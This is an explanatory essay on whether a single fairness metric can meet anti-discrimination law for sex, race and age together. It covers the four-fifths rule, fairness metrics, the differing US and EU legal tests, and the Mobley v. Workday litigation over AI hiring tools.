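# Whether anti-discrimination law can be met by a single fairness standard covering sex, race and age at once

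## What would it mean for software to meet anti-discrimination law?

Anti-discrimination law restricts how employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies may treat people based on characteristics such as sex, race and age, which lawyers call protected attributes. Most of this law is older than the software now used to sort people, but it still applies when an employer rejects an applicant because of a computed score. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the federal employment statutes, took this view in its guidance on hiring software. *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied existing requirements to the new tools and created no separate ones.

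Suppose an employer is thinking of buying a tool that screens job applications and wants to know whether it is lawful. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 and forwards every applicant above a cut-off to a recruiter. The maker would like to answer the employer with a single figure. But the law protects sex, race and age, and every applicant has all three, so that figure would have to show that the tool is lawful for all of them together.

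### Treatment and impact

The main US employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, covers age and has somewhat different tests.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. For sex, the test is whether the employer would have made the same decision about a woman if she had been a man. A screening tool that deducts five points from every woman's score fails this test, whatever its overall results.

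Disparate impact is harder to see. The employer applies the same practice to everyone, but the practice disadvantages a protected group and lacks adequate justification. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate (a finding that historians have questioned, since the company introduced the test requirement on the day Title VII took effect). The Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. A modern equivalent might be a model that has learned from past hires to give higher scores to applicants with an unbroken work history. Even without any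 data on sex, the model would give women lower scores on average, because they take more career breaks to raise children.

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The EU's equality directives do not set a numerical threshold for "particular disadvantage".

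The maker of the screening tool must therefore satisfy two prohibitions that can conflict. Suppose men pass the screening more often than women. The maker could equalise the pass rates by setting a lower cut-off for women, but a man who scored between the two cut-offs would then have a good claim of disparate treatment. A comparison of outcomes cannot by itself rule out disparate treatment, so a single number based on outcomes cannot show that the tool satisfies both prohibitions.

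### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

A number might at least settle disparate-impact claims, which rely heavily on statistics, but that depends on what a court has to decide. Congress wrote the procedure for these claims into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes its three steps, in which the burden of proof moves between the parties.

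A person who sues for disparate impact must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". An imbalance in the workforce is not enough on its own. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the figures did not show which of the company's hiring practices had caused the imbalance.

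For software, the practice could be the score, the cut-off, the program that extracts text from CVs, or the advertisement that drew the applicants. Each can produce its own disparity. But the 1991 statute lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the person suing shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This may matter a good deal for opaque models.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result was no defence to a claim about a test used earlier in the selection process. Black candidates for promotion had passed the written test at about two-thirds of the white rate, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. A software maker that reports only one figure for the end of the hiring process could miss a disparity at an earlier stage that could make the employer liable.

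Once the worker proves the disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion on this question with the worker, but Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991.

Employers usually show that a test is job-related with a validation study. The three recognised kinds show that scores correlate with performance at work, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. All three concern the relation between the score and the job, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap between groups. A test of lifting strength might pass women at half the rate of men in both a warehouse and an insurance office, but the employer might well be able to defend it only in the warehouse.

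Lawyers also disagree about how strong the evidence must be, because Title VII does not define business necessity. The Office of Legal Counsel argued in June 2026 that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests are presumptively job-related. The law firm Husch Blackwell reported that former agency leaders dispute this reading. A tool with the same statistics could therefore be lawful under one reading and unlawful under the other.

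**A less discriminatory alternative.** Even if the employer proves necessity, the person suing can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. With software there are many alternatives, such as a different cut-off, different inputs, or another model trained on the same data.

This last step is hard to capture in a fixed threshold, because it compares the tool with what else the employer could have done. Suppose one tool passes women at 60 per cent of the rate for men, but it predicts performance well and nobody can find a better option. Another passes women at 85 per cent of the rate for men, in a pool so large that chance cannot account for the gap, and a slightly different model would have closed the gap without any disadvantage to the employer. The first employer may win its case and the second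 may lose, despite the second tool's narrower gap.

### The four-fifths rule

Many software makers nonetheless use a number that is well known in this field and is based on selection rates and impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool forwards 120 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 60 per cent and 45 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is

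$$\frac{45/100}{120/200} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75.$$

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for such ratios. Federal agencies will generally treat a "selection rate for any race, sex, or ethnic group" that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally treat its results as evidence of adverse impact.

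The rule, the best-known candidate for a single numerical standard, deliberately omits age. The Guidelines state that they do not apply to duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). The standard may not last even for sex and race. The EEOC's regulatory agenda of July 2026 scheduled a final rule for November rescinding its interpretive guidelines, though the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained that the statutory claim would survive.

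Even for sex and race, the four-fifths rule determines when agencies take notice, not who wins a case. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argued that computer scientists have confused three things that share a name: a body of law, a finding by a court or regulator under that law, and a ratio that anyone can compute from a spreadsheet. They wrote that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the finding.

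Part of their case is that the ratio contains no information about justification or alternatives, two of the steps already described. They also found the ratio inadequate as evidence of a disparity. Someone has to choose the population for comparison. If few of the firefighters who serve Brooklyn are women, their share could be compared with the share of women in Brooklyn or in New York City. Courts have rejected some claims because the comparison population was too broad, but accepted general population figures in others. It also matters whether chance could explain the gap, and on this courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule.

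If 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women pass, the ratio is again 0.75, but chance alone would often produce a gap like that. If 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 54 per cent of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths line, but chance could hardly explain the gap. The Guidelines let agencies disregard a large gap that rests on small numbers and act on a smaller one that is both statistically and practically significant.

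The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or rejections. A tool that passes 98 per cent of men and 96 per cent of women has an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejects women at twice the rate of men.

A tool can pass the software version of the rule and still fall below the regulation's threshold, because the two use different comparison groups. In 2015 Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues defined a data set as having "disparate impact" if the positive rate for the minority group was at most 0.8 times the rate for the majority group. The regulation compares each group with the group that has the highest rate, which need not be the majority. Suppose a tool passes 70 per cent of Asian applicants, 50 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.90 against the white majority, which is above the threshold, but only 0.64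 against Asian applicants. White applicants, at 0.71, also fall below the threshold when compared with Asian applicants.

Watkins and colleagues then looked at how popular fairness toolkits, which are code libraries for checking models, handled the four-fifths threshold in February 2022. Audit-AI's documentation described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to quite different quantities, such as false-positive rates. Its guidance to users was that a model inside the band would "pass" the audit. IBM's AI Fairness 360 presented a similar band as what one typically wants from a fair classifier. Microsoft's Fairlearn did not suggest a threshold, but at least one data scientist who looked for one there borrowed 80 per cent from the IBM toolkit.

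The scale of the problem is less clear than the paper suggests. Its total of at least 600,000 downloads includes more than 390,000 of Fairlearn, a toolkit the paper praises for avoiding the mistake. The paper also sets aside how agencies use the rule in enforcement, where it has a legitimate use. A low ratio is a sensible reason to examine a tool more closely, but it is a mistake to treat a high ratio as proof that the tool complies with the law.

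### Other things one could measure

If the impact ratio is inadequate, another formula might work better. Algorithmic fairness researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors between groups. To define the main ones, let $A$ be the applicant's group, $S$ the score, and $\hat{Y}=1$ the favourable decision. Let $Y=1$ mean that the applicant actually has the outcome the tool is meant to predict, such as good performance after a year in the job.

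Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, so that for any two groups $a$ and $b$

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

The four-fifths rule is a loose version of this, with a tolerance of one-fifth below the highest rate.

Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, which means that good applicants have the same chance of passing in every group, and so do poor ones:

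$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Calibration requires that a given score carry the same probability of the outcome in every group, so that a 70 for a woman is worth what a 70 is worth for a man:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

A group's base rate is the share of its members recorded as having the outcome:

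$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a).$$

The word "recorded" matters in that definition because an employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, and usually from supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. Demographic parity doesn't require this data, but equalised odds and calibration do, so they are less reliable when the records are incomplete or biased.

Title VII does not mention demographic parity, equalised odds or calibration. Demographic parity is the closest to the first step of a disparate-impact claim, which is showing a disparity in selection rates. Equalised odds and calibration also take account of people's actual performance, so they are closer to testing whether a score is job-related. But an employer using a perfectly calibrated score could still be liable if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that met its needs.

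### What "a single standard" could mean

People who ask for a single fairness standard may have either of two things in mind, and the answer could differ between them.

On the strong reading, there is one metric $M$ and one threshold $\tau$, and a tool complies if

$$M(g) \geq \tau \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where the groups include women, Black applicants and people aged 40 or over, and also every combination, such as Black women aged 40 or over. Passing has to count as proof of compliance. If passing merely meant that nobody had yet found a reason to investigate, the standard would be an alarm like the four-fifths rule, and the maker would still have no answer for the employer.

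On the weak reading, one regulation or audit procedure covers all the attributes but contains different tests for them. It might prescribe a comparison of selection rates for sex and race, a different inquiry for age, and a separate check for combinations of attributes. The software's maker would then follow one document but report several numbers, and would need some legal judgement to do so.

The weak reading requires much less, and a legislature could satisfy it largely by good drafting. The strong reading should be tested first because it would give the software's maker a fixed standard to build to, like a pressure rating. Its first requirement is that the law treat a given disparity the same way whether the disadvantaged group is women, Black applicants or older workers.

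## How do the legal tests for sex, race and age differ?

Suppose the CV-screening tool passes women at 70 per cent of the rate for men, Black applicants at 70 per cent of the rate for white applicants, and applicants aged 40 or over at 70 per cent of the rate for younger ones. A single fairness standard would apply the same test to all three gaps, but US employment law sets a weaker test for age. The employer must prove business necessity to defend the sex and race gaps, but needs only a reasonable explanation other than age to defend the age gap. If the job is in Chicago or Atlanta, it may not need even that, because the federal appeals courts there do not let outside applicants bring disparate-impact claims about age.

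The table compares the three attributes on five points. The first four US rows concern employment, where Title VII covers sex and race and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) covers age.

| Question | Law | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law protect? | US | Men and women | People of every race | People aged 40 or over, when the employer favours someone younger |
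| | EU | Men and women | People of every racial or ethnic origin | People of every age |
| Can an employer justify open use of the attribute? | US | Yes, if the job truly requires it | No occupational exception | Yes, if the job truly requires it |
| | EU | Yes, if the job truly requires it | Yes, if the job truly requires it | Yes, if the job truly requires it, and for other legitimate aims |
| What excuses a disparity? | US | Business necessity, if there is no less discriminatory alternative | Same as for sex | A reasonable factor other than age |
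| | EU | An appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim | Same as for sex | Same as for sex |
| What link must a worker prove for disparate treatment? | US | Sex was a motivating factor | Race was a motivating factor | The decision would have been different but for age |
| | EU | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the employer must then disprove | Same as for sex | Same as for sex |
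| Which main areas does the law cover beyond employment? | US (federal) | Credit, housing, federally funded education and health care | Credit, housing, federally funded programmes, public accommodations, private contracts | Credit, federally funded programmes |
| | EU | Goods and services, social security | Goods and services, housing, education, health care, social protection | None under the equality directives |

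### Who can complain of a gap

Title VII protects everyone against discrimination by sex or race. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court held that two white employees accused of stealing antifreeze could sue the company that dismissed them but kept a Black employee accused of the same theft. Several appeals courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence, but the Court rejected that rule in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). A metric for sex or race can therefore measure gaps in both directions.

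The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) bars employers from favoring younger workers over older ones, but not the reverse. In the leading case, *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. Cline* (2004), a company had agreed with a union to stop providing health benefits to future retirees, except for current workers who were at least 50. Workers in their forties complained that the agreement discriminated against them because of their age. They lost, even though they were old enough for the ADEA to protect them and the agreement did draw a line by age. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that Congress had meant to stop employers from disadvantaging older workers, and it saw no sign that younger workers had been suffering at their elders' expense.

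So if a tool passes 60 per cent of applicants over 40 and 40 per cent of those under 40, the younger group has an impact ratio of 0.67, and a standard that compared every group with the most successful one would fail the tool. The ADEA gives the younger applicants no claim. (Some states, New Jersey among them, do protect younger adults.)

A metric for age needs to do more than compare people on either side of 40. That age determines who may bring a claim, but the claimant can be compared with someone else who is 40 or older. In *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a 56-year-old who loses a job to a 40-year-old can sue, because what matters is the difference in age, not whether the replacement is also in the protected class.

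*Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017) extended this reasoning to disparate impact. The company had laid off about a hundred salaried employees, and several over 50 argued that the layoffs fell most heavily on people their age. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, let them compare workers 50 and over with everyone younger. Three other appeals courts had refused to allow such subgroup claims.

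The choice of age groups to compare can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 applicants under 40, 70 of 100 in their forties and 30 of 100 aged 50 or over. Half of those aged 40 or over pass, the same as for the under-40s, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But applicants aged 50 or over pass at 30 per cent, against 60 per cent for everyone younger, a ratio of 0.5. In courts that follow *Karlo*, an applicant could use the second comparison to begin a claim.

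A tool that favours people in their forties may still be unfair to people in their sixties. Employers object that a plaintiff could try one dividing line after another until some age band appeared disadvantaged by chance. That is a fair statistical concern, and courts can address it by examining how the plaintiff's expert chose the bands. Whoever writes a single standard still has to decide where to divide age, a continuous attribute, because the statute doesn't specify the dividing lines.

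### When an employer may use the attribute openly

Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin where that trait is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it. This exception does not cover race. The ADEA has a matching exception for age.

Courts read the exception narrowly. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court let Alabama hire only men for some guard posts in its violent, badly understaffed men's prisons. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), it refused to let a battery maker keep fertile women out of jobs that exposed them to lead, because fertility did not affect how well they made batteries. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), it upheld a verdict against an airline that forced flight engineers to retire at 60. To set such an age limit, an employer must show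 either that substantially everyone over the limit would be unable to do the job safely or that it cannot practicably test people individually.

An employer could thus have a lawful reason, in a few unusual jobs, to program a sex or age requirement into its screening software. It could never defend a race requirement in this way. A rule that forbade any direct effect of a protected attribute on the score would match the law on occupational requirements for race, but be slightly too strict for sex and age. (Title VII also bans adjusting test scores by race or sex, and the ADEA has no equivalent ban.)

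### How much the attribute must have mattered

Suppose a model deducts two points from every woman's score, and one woman misses the cut-off by ten points, so she would have failed even without the deduction. She can still establish a violation of Title VII, because Congress changed the law in 1991 so that a worker need only prove that sex or race was a motivating factor in the decision. If the employer then proves that it would have rejected her anyway, she can't recover damages or get the job, but a court can still declare the practice unlawful and award her legal costs.

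If the model deducts the two points for being over 50, an older applicant who misses the cut-off by ten points will probably lose an age claim, because the applicant would have been rejected without the deduction. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), a 54-year-old insurance executive said that his employer had demoted him because of his age. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an ADEA plaintiff must prove that age was the but-for cause, meaning that the employer would have decided differently without it. The majority noted that Congress had amended both statutes in 1991 but added the motivating-factor provision only to Title VII.

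An applicant who missed the cut-off by one point could win under either test. But an auditor counting violations would count more people for sex than for age, even if the same deduction were applied to the same scores. For race, the test depends on which statute the applicant invokes. Section 1981, a civil-rights law from 1866 that guarantees equal rights to make contracts, covers race but not sex or age. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that claims under Section 1981 also require but-for causation.

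### What excuses a disparity

Title VII and the ADEA differ most on disparate impact, and this difference bears most directly on a numerical standard. For many years it was unclear whether the ADEA allowed disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that it did, but on terms much more favorable to employers than under Title VII.

The city of Jackson, Mississippi, raised its police officers' pay and gave proportionately larger increases to those with less than five years' service. Most officers over 40 had served longer than that, so they gained less. The Court accepted that the ADEA covers disparate impact but ruled against the officers because they had not identified a specific practice that caused the disparity. The city also had a reasonable explanation, the need to match what neighbouring forces paid junior officers.

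Two features of the statute led the Court to this conclusion. The ADEA permits an employer to act on a "reasonable factor other than age", a defence with no counterpart in the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII. And when Congress overrode parts of *Wards Cove* in 1991, it amended only Title VII, so the older, stricter approach to identifying a practice still applies to age claims. The 1991 amendments let a court treat an inseparable decision process as one practice in sex and race claims, but not in age claims.

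In age cases, *Smith* also removed the last step of the Title VII procedure. The city might have had other ways to raise junior officers' pay that harmed older officers less, but the Court held that such alternatives are not part of the reasonableness test. An employer can therefore concede that a less discriminatory alternative exists and still win an age case, but not a sex or race case.

Three years later, in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory*, the Court held that the employer must prove it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and that the worker need not prove otherwise. Knolls, a government contractor that had to cut staff, had told its managers to score employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, with extra points for years of service. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Court also confirmed that the business-necessity test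 does not apply in these cases.

Many hiring tools resemble the Knolls scoring system. One might favour applicants who recently trained in a particular programming language, and pass older applicants and women less often, by the same ratio. To defend the effect on women, the employer would have to show that recent training is job-related and necessary, and might still lose if a short coding test would serve as well. To defend the effect on older applicants, it would have to show that preferring recent training is reasonable. Many employers could meet the test for age but fail the one for sex.

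This difference might shrink if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's lenient reading of business necessity, because the defence for sex and race would then be close to the one for age. That would weaken protection for sex and race, though courts would still have to consider less discriminatory alternatives under Title VII.

### Whether a rejected applicant can sue

Hiring software mostly affects outside applicants, for whom the ADEA's protection is least certain. The ADEA's disparate-impact provision makes it unlawful for an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of employment opportunities because of age. Title VII's equivalent provision covers "employees or applicants for employment". Congress added applicants to that provision in 1972 but never added them to the ADEA's.

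Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age discrimination because they are not employees. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the full Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected such a claim by Richard Villarreal, who had applied for a sales job at 49. Under the company's guidelines, recruiters were to look for people two or three years out of college and avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), the full Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected a claim by Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer. He had applied for a post limited to people with three to seven years' experience, and the company hired a 29-year-old. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

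Both majorities relied on the word "employees" and on the contrast with Title VII. The dissenters pointed to the phrase "any individual" and found it odd that, under the majorities' reading, an employee seeking a transfer could challenge the seven-year limit but an outsider seeking the same job could not. The majorities have a strong textual case, but it is hard to see why a Congress concerned about older people who could not find work would have wanted that result. Rejected applicants in both circuits can still sue for disparate treatment, but they must prove that the employer acted because of age, which is harder when a model has merely learned to rank applicants with short careers higher.

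In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, reached the opposite conclusion and allowed applicants to bring age disparate-impact claims against the software company Workday (HR Dive, 2026). Workday had argued that the ADEA excludes applicants because Congress had tried and failed to add them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, and she found the EEOC's long-standing view that the Act covers applicants persuasive. Her ruling does not bind other courts. The same tool with the same ratio can therefore expose an employer to an applicant's age claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago, while sex and race claims are available in both cities.

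### Credit: a scoring system that may use age

The order of strictness changes again outside employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race or age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars lenders from considering sex or race when they evaluate an applicant, even if those attributes predict repayment. But a lender may use age as a predictive factor in a credit-scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which means roughly that the lender built the system from data on good and bad borrowers, validated it by accepted statistical methods and rechecks it periodically.

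The system may not assign a negative value to the age of applicants who are 62 or over. Under the regulation, they must receive at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group, and no fewer than the lender's experience with them warrants. Suppose a lender awards 10 points to people under 30, 20 to those aged 30 to 44 and 30 to those aged 45 to 61. It must then give a 70-year-old at least 30. This rule does not prevent the lender from giving a 25-year-old 20 points fewer than a 45-year-old because of age.

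In a judgmental system, where an employee weighs the application without such a score, a lender may consider age only to assess something relevant to creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan. The permission for scoring systems is in both the Act and Regulation B, so an agency could not abolish it by rewriting the regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate-impact liability from it. That proposal dealt with neutral practices and did not change the scoring rule for age.

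A single standard for both hiring and lending would thus need to forbid credit scores from using sex or race, but allow them to use age for applicants up to 61 and ensure that age did not count against applicants aged 62 or over. No single threshold on an impact ratio could express that, because the rule governs how many points the lender assigns to age, not how many people it approves.

### Europe: the same excuse, different exceptions

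For indirect discrimination at work, European Union law comes much closer than United States law to applying one test to every protected attribute, though it still sets no numerical threshold. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 covers age along with religion, disability and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54 covers sex. All three excuse an indirectly discriminatory practice on the same terms, and all three shift the burden of proof to the employer once a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination.

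EU law allows more direct discrimination by age than by sex or race. Under all three directives, member states may allow an employer to require a particular sex, race or age if the nature of the job makes it a genuine and proportionate requirement. Title VII, by contrast, has no such exception for race. Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 adds an exception for age alone, letting states allow openly different treatment if a legitimate aim, such as employment policy or vocational training, objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The article's examples include a maximum recruitment age where the job needs long training before retirement.

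The same age limit can be lawful for one job and unlawful for another. In *Wolf* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German state's maximum age of 30 for fire service recruits, on evidence that very few firefighters over 45 were fit enough to fight fires. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected a maximum age of 30 for local police recruits in Oviedo, Spain. Both limits result in a selection rate of zero for applicants over 30, and only the facts about the two jobs distinguish them.

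EU age law also protects the young. A German company dismissed Seda Kücükdeveci at 28, after she had worked there since she was 18. German law ignored service before the age of 25 in calculating notice, so the company credited her with three years instead of ten. In 2010 the Court of Justice found that this was unjustified age discrimination. An American worker in her position could not use the ADEA, both because she was under 40 and because the rule favoured older colleagues.

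The directives cover different areas. Directive 2000/43 extends protection against race discrimination to education, social protection, health care, and goods and services, including housing. Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination at work, and Directive 2004/113 covers it in goods and services. Directive 2000/78, which includes age, covers only employment. The European Commission proposed in 2008 to extend its protections to goods and services, but the proposal needed the agreement of every member state and stalled for years.

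The effects are easiest to see in insurance. Directive 2004/113 originally let member states permit insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court held that an exception with no time limit contradicted the directive's purpose of equal treatment for men and women. It did not find the insurers' statistics wrong.

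A car insurer in the EU may not charge a young man more because he is a man, even if men of his age have more accidents. EU law does not stop it from charging him more because he is 20, though national law may. The US Supreme Court had ruled similarly on sex in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), against an employer that took nearly 15 per cent more from women's pay for their pensions because women live longer on average. The law thus gives statistical accuracy more weight for age than for sex, which is a problem for any standard based on calibration. An insurer that removes sex from its model may overestimate the risk of one sex and underestimate that of the other, and the law requires it to accept the error.

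The special position of age is clearest in British law. Under the Equality Act 2010, treating someone worse because of age is not direct discrimination if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but the Act provides no such general justification for sex or race. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a law firm had made a partner retire at 65. The UK Supreme Court accepted that sharing opportunities between generations could be a legitimate aim, and sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether 65 was a proportionate age. The tribunal later found that it was.

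### One tool and several tests: *Mobley v. Workday*

A pending American case applies these different tests to software sold by Workday, which employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. One of these tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and labels the match strong, good, fair or low.

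No court has found that Workday's hiring tools discriminate. In July 2024 Judge Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability go forward because Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She rejected the claims of intentional discrimination, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which cites Reuters. The plaintiffs are therefore pursuing disparate impact, the kind of claim for which the tests for race and age differ most.

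**Race.** The claim concerns Black applicants and falls under Title VII. One plaintiff tried to add a claim that the tools also disadvantaged Asian Americans, but Lin dismissed it on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the tools disadvantage Asian American applicants, and a finding about Black applicants would not settle it either.

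**Sex.** In November 2025, the plaintiffs suing Workday asked to add a sex discrimination claim under Title VII, and sex, race and age claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin allowed the late amendment, and her June 2026 order also let the California claims proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, California law could cover applicants who lived outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Workday must now defend the tool under both state and federal law on all three attributes.

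The age claim in Mobley's case against Workday has gone furthest, through a procedure that does not apply to the Title VII claims. The ADEA takes its rules for group lawsuits from a wage statute that requires each person to choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had allegedly scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Judge Lin reasoned that they shared one central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, even though their qualifications and the employers' settings varied.

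The judge said the applicants would first have to prove three elements: a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them. She took these from an earlier appeal about religious discrimination under Title VII. At that stage an age claim looks much like a race or sex claim, and one set of statistics could in principle serve all three. The tests differ at the next stage, when Workday gives its reasons.

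After Workday lost its argument about outside applicants in March 2026, it asked to appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Judge Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later ruling against Workday could still bring the disagreement with *Villarreal* and *Kleber* before that court.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposed certifying the classes, and the other asked the court to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argued that for the overwhelming majority of them there was no evidence that its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications.

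The motion is a normal step and does not mean that the age claim has failed. Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and the defendant can ask the court to re-examine it once the parties have exchanged evidence. Workday's arguments at this second stage are stronger. It pointed out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from individual rejections, but it does not show whether the features lowered older applicants' pass rates. Showing that would require comparing pass rates by age.

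That comparison may not be possible. Workday told the court that the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, so their expert had not analysed age. Applicant records from Workday's customers might have helped, but the court declined to make Workday produce them because they are in accounts that Workday is not free to open, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). Law360 reported that Workday's bias-testing data is privileged, so the plaintiffs can't use that either.

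Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she decertifies the collective, the people who joined it will have to pursue their federal age claims individually. The race and sex claims will depend on her separate decision about the classes.

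## How does the law treat discrimination on combined grounds?

A 55-year-old Black woman rejected by Workday's software would belong to the race, sex and age classes that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have asked the court to certify. Her lawyers would compare Black applicants with white ones, women with men, and older people with younger ones. If the software marked down only older Black women, all three comparisons might look acceptable because the other members of each class would be doing well. Whether she could then sue as an older Black woman depends on the court, and the best-known American ruling on such claims rejected them.

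### *DeGraffenreid* and Crenshaw's criticism

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors laid off workers at its St. Louis assembly plant in reverse order of hiring, as its union agreement required. Five Black women who lost their jobs sued. They argued that they had little seniority only because the company had kept Black women out in earlier years. Before 1970 it had employed just one Black woman there, as a janitor, though it had employed Black men and white women.

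The trial court in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976) considered the plaintiffs' sex and race claims separately. General Motors had hired women for years, so the court saw no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could prolong. It told the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim by joining another lawsuit against the company. They replied that this would defeat the purpose of their own suit, which concerned Black women specifically. The court answered that they could not combine two remedies into a "super-remedy", and that creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box.

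An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims in 1977, but it did so because the Supreme Court had just ruled that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems, even when they carry forward discrimination from before the Act. The famous refusal to combine race and sex claims is therefore the opinion of a single trial judge, and the appeals judges said they did not entirely agree with the trial court's reasoning on race and sex.

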